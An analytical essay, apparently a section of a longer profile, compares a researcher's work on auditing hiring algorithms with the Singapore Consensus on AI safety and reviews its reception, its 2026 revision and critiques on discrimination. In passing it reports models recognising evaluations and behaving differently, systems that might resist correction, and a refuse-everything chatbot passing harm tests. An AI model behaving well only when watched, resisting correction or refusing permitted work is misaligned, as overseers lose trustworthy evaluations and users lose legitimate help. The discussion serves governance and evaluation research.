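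New York City still has trouble keeping track of the AI tools it uses. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reported that the city had only partially implemented the comptroller's 2023 recommendations on government use of AI. Route Fifty noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. The office where Chen works or used to work replied that the latest annual count included a record number of tools.

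### Comparison with the Consensus

Validity is the subject on which Chen's work is closest to the Singapore Consensus. The Consensus's section on metrology covers construct validity, which was his concern with "employability" scores, and external validity, which was his concern with the repurposed music recommender.

The overlap is smaller on third-party audits. The Consensus concentrates on secure access for evaluators, and Chen and Storchan had described a similar conflict between explanation and confidentiality. Chen's comments on the hiring law add the problem of an auditor who has all the necessary access but can't publish the findings. There is also some tension over test data. Chen wanted the US standards agency, NIST, to curate data sets so that results would be comparable, whereas Bengio and colleagues want test material to stay secret. A standards body could meet both aims by publishing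 the method and withholding the questions.

Many auditing researchers hold similar views, so these parallels don't show that Chen influenced the document. In comments on the hiring law, the auditing company Holistic AI also warned about small samples, and the New York Civil Liberties Union also wanted audits to test whether tools measure abilities that a job requires. Three months before Chen used the coin toss, Parity described a tool that is fair only because it doesn't work. He may have brought that argument to Parity or picked it up there.

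Some of Chen's methods would be hard to apply to general-purpose AI. An impact ratio requires a favourable outcome and defined groups to compare. A chatbot that writes code and answers medical questions has no single selection rate. If an employer uses it to rank job applicants, an auditor can calculate one but can't infer much from it about the chatbot's other uses.

The work on proxy models carries over better, since developers also use uncertain classifiers to look for misuse. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 conversations a 30% probability of being harmful, and these probabilities are accurate. A developer that counts only conversations above 50% will find none, while adding up the probabilities gives the correct estimate of 300. As with estimating race, the method depends on accurate probabilities, and users who disguise what they are doing will make them less accurate.

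Small samples are less of a problem with chatbots, because a tester can run a chatbot thousands of times but can't create more job applicants. But rare failures still require very large tests. After 17 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a thousand, the limit falls to 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. These limits hold only if the test questions resemble what people will ask.

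The coin toss also has a counterpart among chatbots. One that refuses every request would pass any test for harmful answers, so an evaluator has to measure usefulness as well. Chen's concern about contracts applies almost unchanged, because a company that pays for an evaluation of its chatbot can restrict the tests and the publication of results, just as a hiring vendor can. The secure infrastructure that the Consensus recommends would not prevent this, since it governs what an evaluator can see but does not cover what the evaluator may publish.

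## How the Consensus was received and revised

Most of the published praise for the Singapore Consensus comes from people who helped to produce it. Staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which organised the conference, wrote *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's site. They write that the conference brought together "the best global minds", and they expect the Consensus to give countries a common language for working together on research, but they give no example of anyone using the document. The article carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's.

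In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) told participants at the second conference that she and Tegmark had just discussed how unexpectedly timely the work had proven. She also mentioned "offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus. Such funding would be an important effect, but she named no funder, project or amount. Teo and Tegmark were also judging their own work, since her ministry supported the first conference and he helped plan it.

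The Consensus also came up at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) includes a transcript in which Eileen Donahoe, an investor and former US diplomat, lists it with the International AI Safety Report among the frameworks already available to governments. She isn't a listed contributor to either edition of the Consensus, but its planners had close links to the session. Russell directs an association that co-hosted the session, and Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, supported it.

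### Press coverage

Euronews presented the Consensus as a response to the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration. Davies's *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* quoted Tegmark as saying that the summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

The comparison is weaker than it looks because governments in Paris had to decide whether to sign a political text, while people in Singapore attended as individuals and agreed on what to research. Their agreement did not commit any government to anything. Davies wrote that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, which makes the meeting sound more like a summit than it was. Tegmark hoped that before the next summit, in India, governments would start treating AI like biotechnology, where new drugs have to pass trials. When that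 summit came, Donahoe still described AI risk management as fragmented between jurisdictions and not binding enough on developers.

The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* stressed oversight, including off-switches and methods for supervising systems that might resist correction. It is a fairly full summary of the document but quotes no outside experts. Davies's article quoted only Tegmark and Xue, both members of the planning committee.

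*DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a news item from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, came out a week before the Consensus. It reports that one of the centre's fellows sat on the risk assessment panel, and contains no opinion on the result.

### The second edition

The organisers had called the Consensus a living document, and they revised it. In *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited people to a workshop on "what's working, what's missing, and what needs to change" in the 2025 text. The hosts welcomed ethicists and people who had never read the Consensus, and the invitation page lists 38 people as going. The workshop was a real attempt to hear from new people, although the media authority supported it and two of the hosts employed contributors to the first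 edition.

More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the new edition in July. All eight original planners stayed on, and six others joined them on the steering committee, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The new edition is good evidence that the organisers and many researchers still found the project worth their time, but much weaker evidence that anyone had changed their research because of the first edition.

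Much of the old text remains. The passage on safety cases still incorrectly refers to section 1.6, although chapter 1 now ends at 1.5. Metrology no longer has its own section.

The main structural change is a fourth area, societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues say they added it because a growing number of incidents has shown that prevention is not enough. Prevention can fail with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company can add filters to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already copied, and users can remove the safeguards.

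Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model acquired a dangerous skill in January, an open one might match it between April and the following January. Society would have roughly that long to prepare, for example by patching vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Testing had also become harder because some models recognised when they were being evaluated and behaved differently. The research organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often mentioned that it was being tested, and concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. In the 2025 edition's terms, this is a failure of external validity, because good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use.

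### From research to adoption

In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods". They add that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. The chapter on development makes a weaker claim, that "some" incidents were "likely" preventable using established techniques such as fine-tuning, red-teaming and monitoring. The chapter's version is probably more reliable.

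Even the cautious version matters for a document about research priorities, because if a company could have prevented an incident with methods it already had, more research on those methods would not have helped. Bengio and colleagues respond partly by proposing research into why companies fail to apply known safeguards. On sexual abuse images of children, they describe the science as comparatively mature and the main challenges as standardisation, adoption and building safeguards that users can't easily remove. Only the last of these is mainly a technical problem.

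The companion report on AI agents is closer to practice. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of systems that can act on their own, and groups them by stage:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

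Auditability ordinarily means that an agent's actions leave records from which someone else can later work out what it did and whether it should have. Suppose an agent with access to a company's email sends a confidential file to a stranger. Least privilege would have limited the files it could open, and a traceable identity would show which agent was responsible. An auditable agent would also have left a record of the steps that led to the mistake. Since the principle applies at the design stage, the builder has to provide for these records in advance.

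Keeping records doesn't settle who may read them or publish what they show, which was Chen's worry about audits of hiring software. The main report comes closer to addressing this problem, because Bengio and colleagues now list how auditors should report their findings as an open question, in a passage that cites work from 2026.

### Does it rank anything?

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Consensus did not explicitly rank research areas. The new edition gives funders more guidance on priorities. Bengio and colleagues call it a "prioritised research agenda" and identify three groups of problems as critical after the past year's developments: misuse, open-weight models, and systems that undermine oversight. They also sort the research into seven policy areas and list the most urgent directions in each.

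The seven lists contain about 35 directions, in no stated order, and five more apply to every area. The closest thing to a deadline is a remark that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. The lists are useful for checking whether a research programme has missed a subject, but much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget.

### Can it leave out policy?

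The Decoder reported, without objecting, that the planners had intentionally left out political questions. The 2025 edition had already called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient, and the IMDA staff writing on the OECD's site acknowledged that Southeast Asia would also need agreement on other areas of governance. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described the Consensus as "not a policy document", although it now includes a note explaining the research to policymakers.

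Excluding policy research has a practical advantage, because researchers from rival countries can agree that a test is unreliable without agreeing on what a government should do about it. But the exclusion has become harder to defend now that Bengio and colleagues themselves blame some incidents on developers not using methods they already have. Getting companies to use those methods is largely a question of policy.

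In New Delhi, Teo used an example from aviation to describe the gap between research and rules, according to Digital Watch. Large aircraft such as the A380 leave turbulent air behind them, so regulators have to decide how far back other planes should stay. Singapore needed extensive research and testing under different conditions before it could set a distance. A list of research priorities can start that kind of work for AI, but someone still has to set the rules and enforce them.

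### Does it neglect discrimination?

The most detailed criticism is aimed at AI safety research in general. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro argue that the field counts weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as safety problems but leaves racism and other discrimination to AI ethics. They cite the 2025 Consensus as one of the research agendas that use this narrow definition.

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. This result partly reflects the method, because the classification rules put most work on social bias in language models under ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused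 on race, whatever their category. Only three described racial harm in terms of safety. That is stronger evidence of a divide, though an abstract can leave out much of what a paper discusses.

The Consensus is broader than their definition. Its 2025 edition already included field tests of AI's effects on inequality, privacy and work. The 2026 edition gives present harms more space, with policy areas for child safety and for mental health, and Bengio and colleagues call research on wider social effects "greatly under-emphasized". They also ask researchers to consider under-represented people, including the billions who don't use generative AI. But none of the seven policy areas is about discrimination.

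Bengio and colleagues can partly answer that their scope excludes models built only to score loans or rank job applicants. But that doesn't cover language models that make racist decisions based on a person's dialect, which Silva and Oduro cite as a documented harm, or harm caused by the safeguards themselves. Several of the papers Silva and Oduro classified found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English.

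The Consensus recommends both kinds of safeguard, so this second problem falls well within its subject. To measure it, an evaluator would have to compare the groups' error rates as well as their success rates. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages from one group and 6% from another, the success rates are 98% and 94%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.94 / 0.98, or about 0.96. That easily passes the four-fifths rule used in hiring, even though the second group's harmless messages are blocked three times as often.

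Companies could also set risk thresholds for discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two companies that include discrimination in their safety frameworks. NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, while Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The Consensus already asks for agreed thresholds, so extending them to discrimination would not require a new kind of research agenda.

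Someone who worries mainly about human extinction could make the opposite complaint, because loss of control is only one of the seven policy areas and comes last. The document is broad enough to be acceptable to a hundred people, but that breadth gives both kinds of reader less than they would want.

### Chen and the 2026 edition

None of this coverage discusses Chen. His name appears in Silva and Oduro's paper only in the reference list, where the entry for the 2025 Consensus names every author. Silva and Oduro don't mention his work on fair lending, although it deals with the kind of harm they think the field neglects.

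The published 2026 edition does not list Chen among its contributors, steering committee, writing coordinators or secretariat. Only about 30 of the 86 people named as authors in 2025 appear in Bengio and colleagues' new list, so more than 50 others are missing too, including Agnes Delaborde, the French evaluation specialist, and Siméon Campos, whose work on risk thresholds the Consensus cites. Rumman Chowdhury is still listed. The list does not include reasons for anyone's absence.
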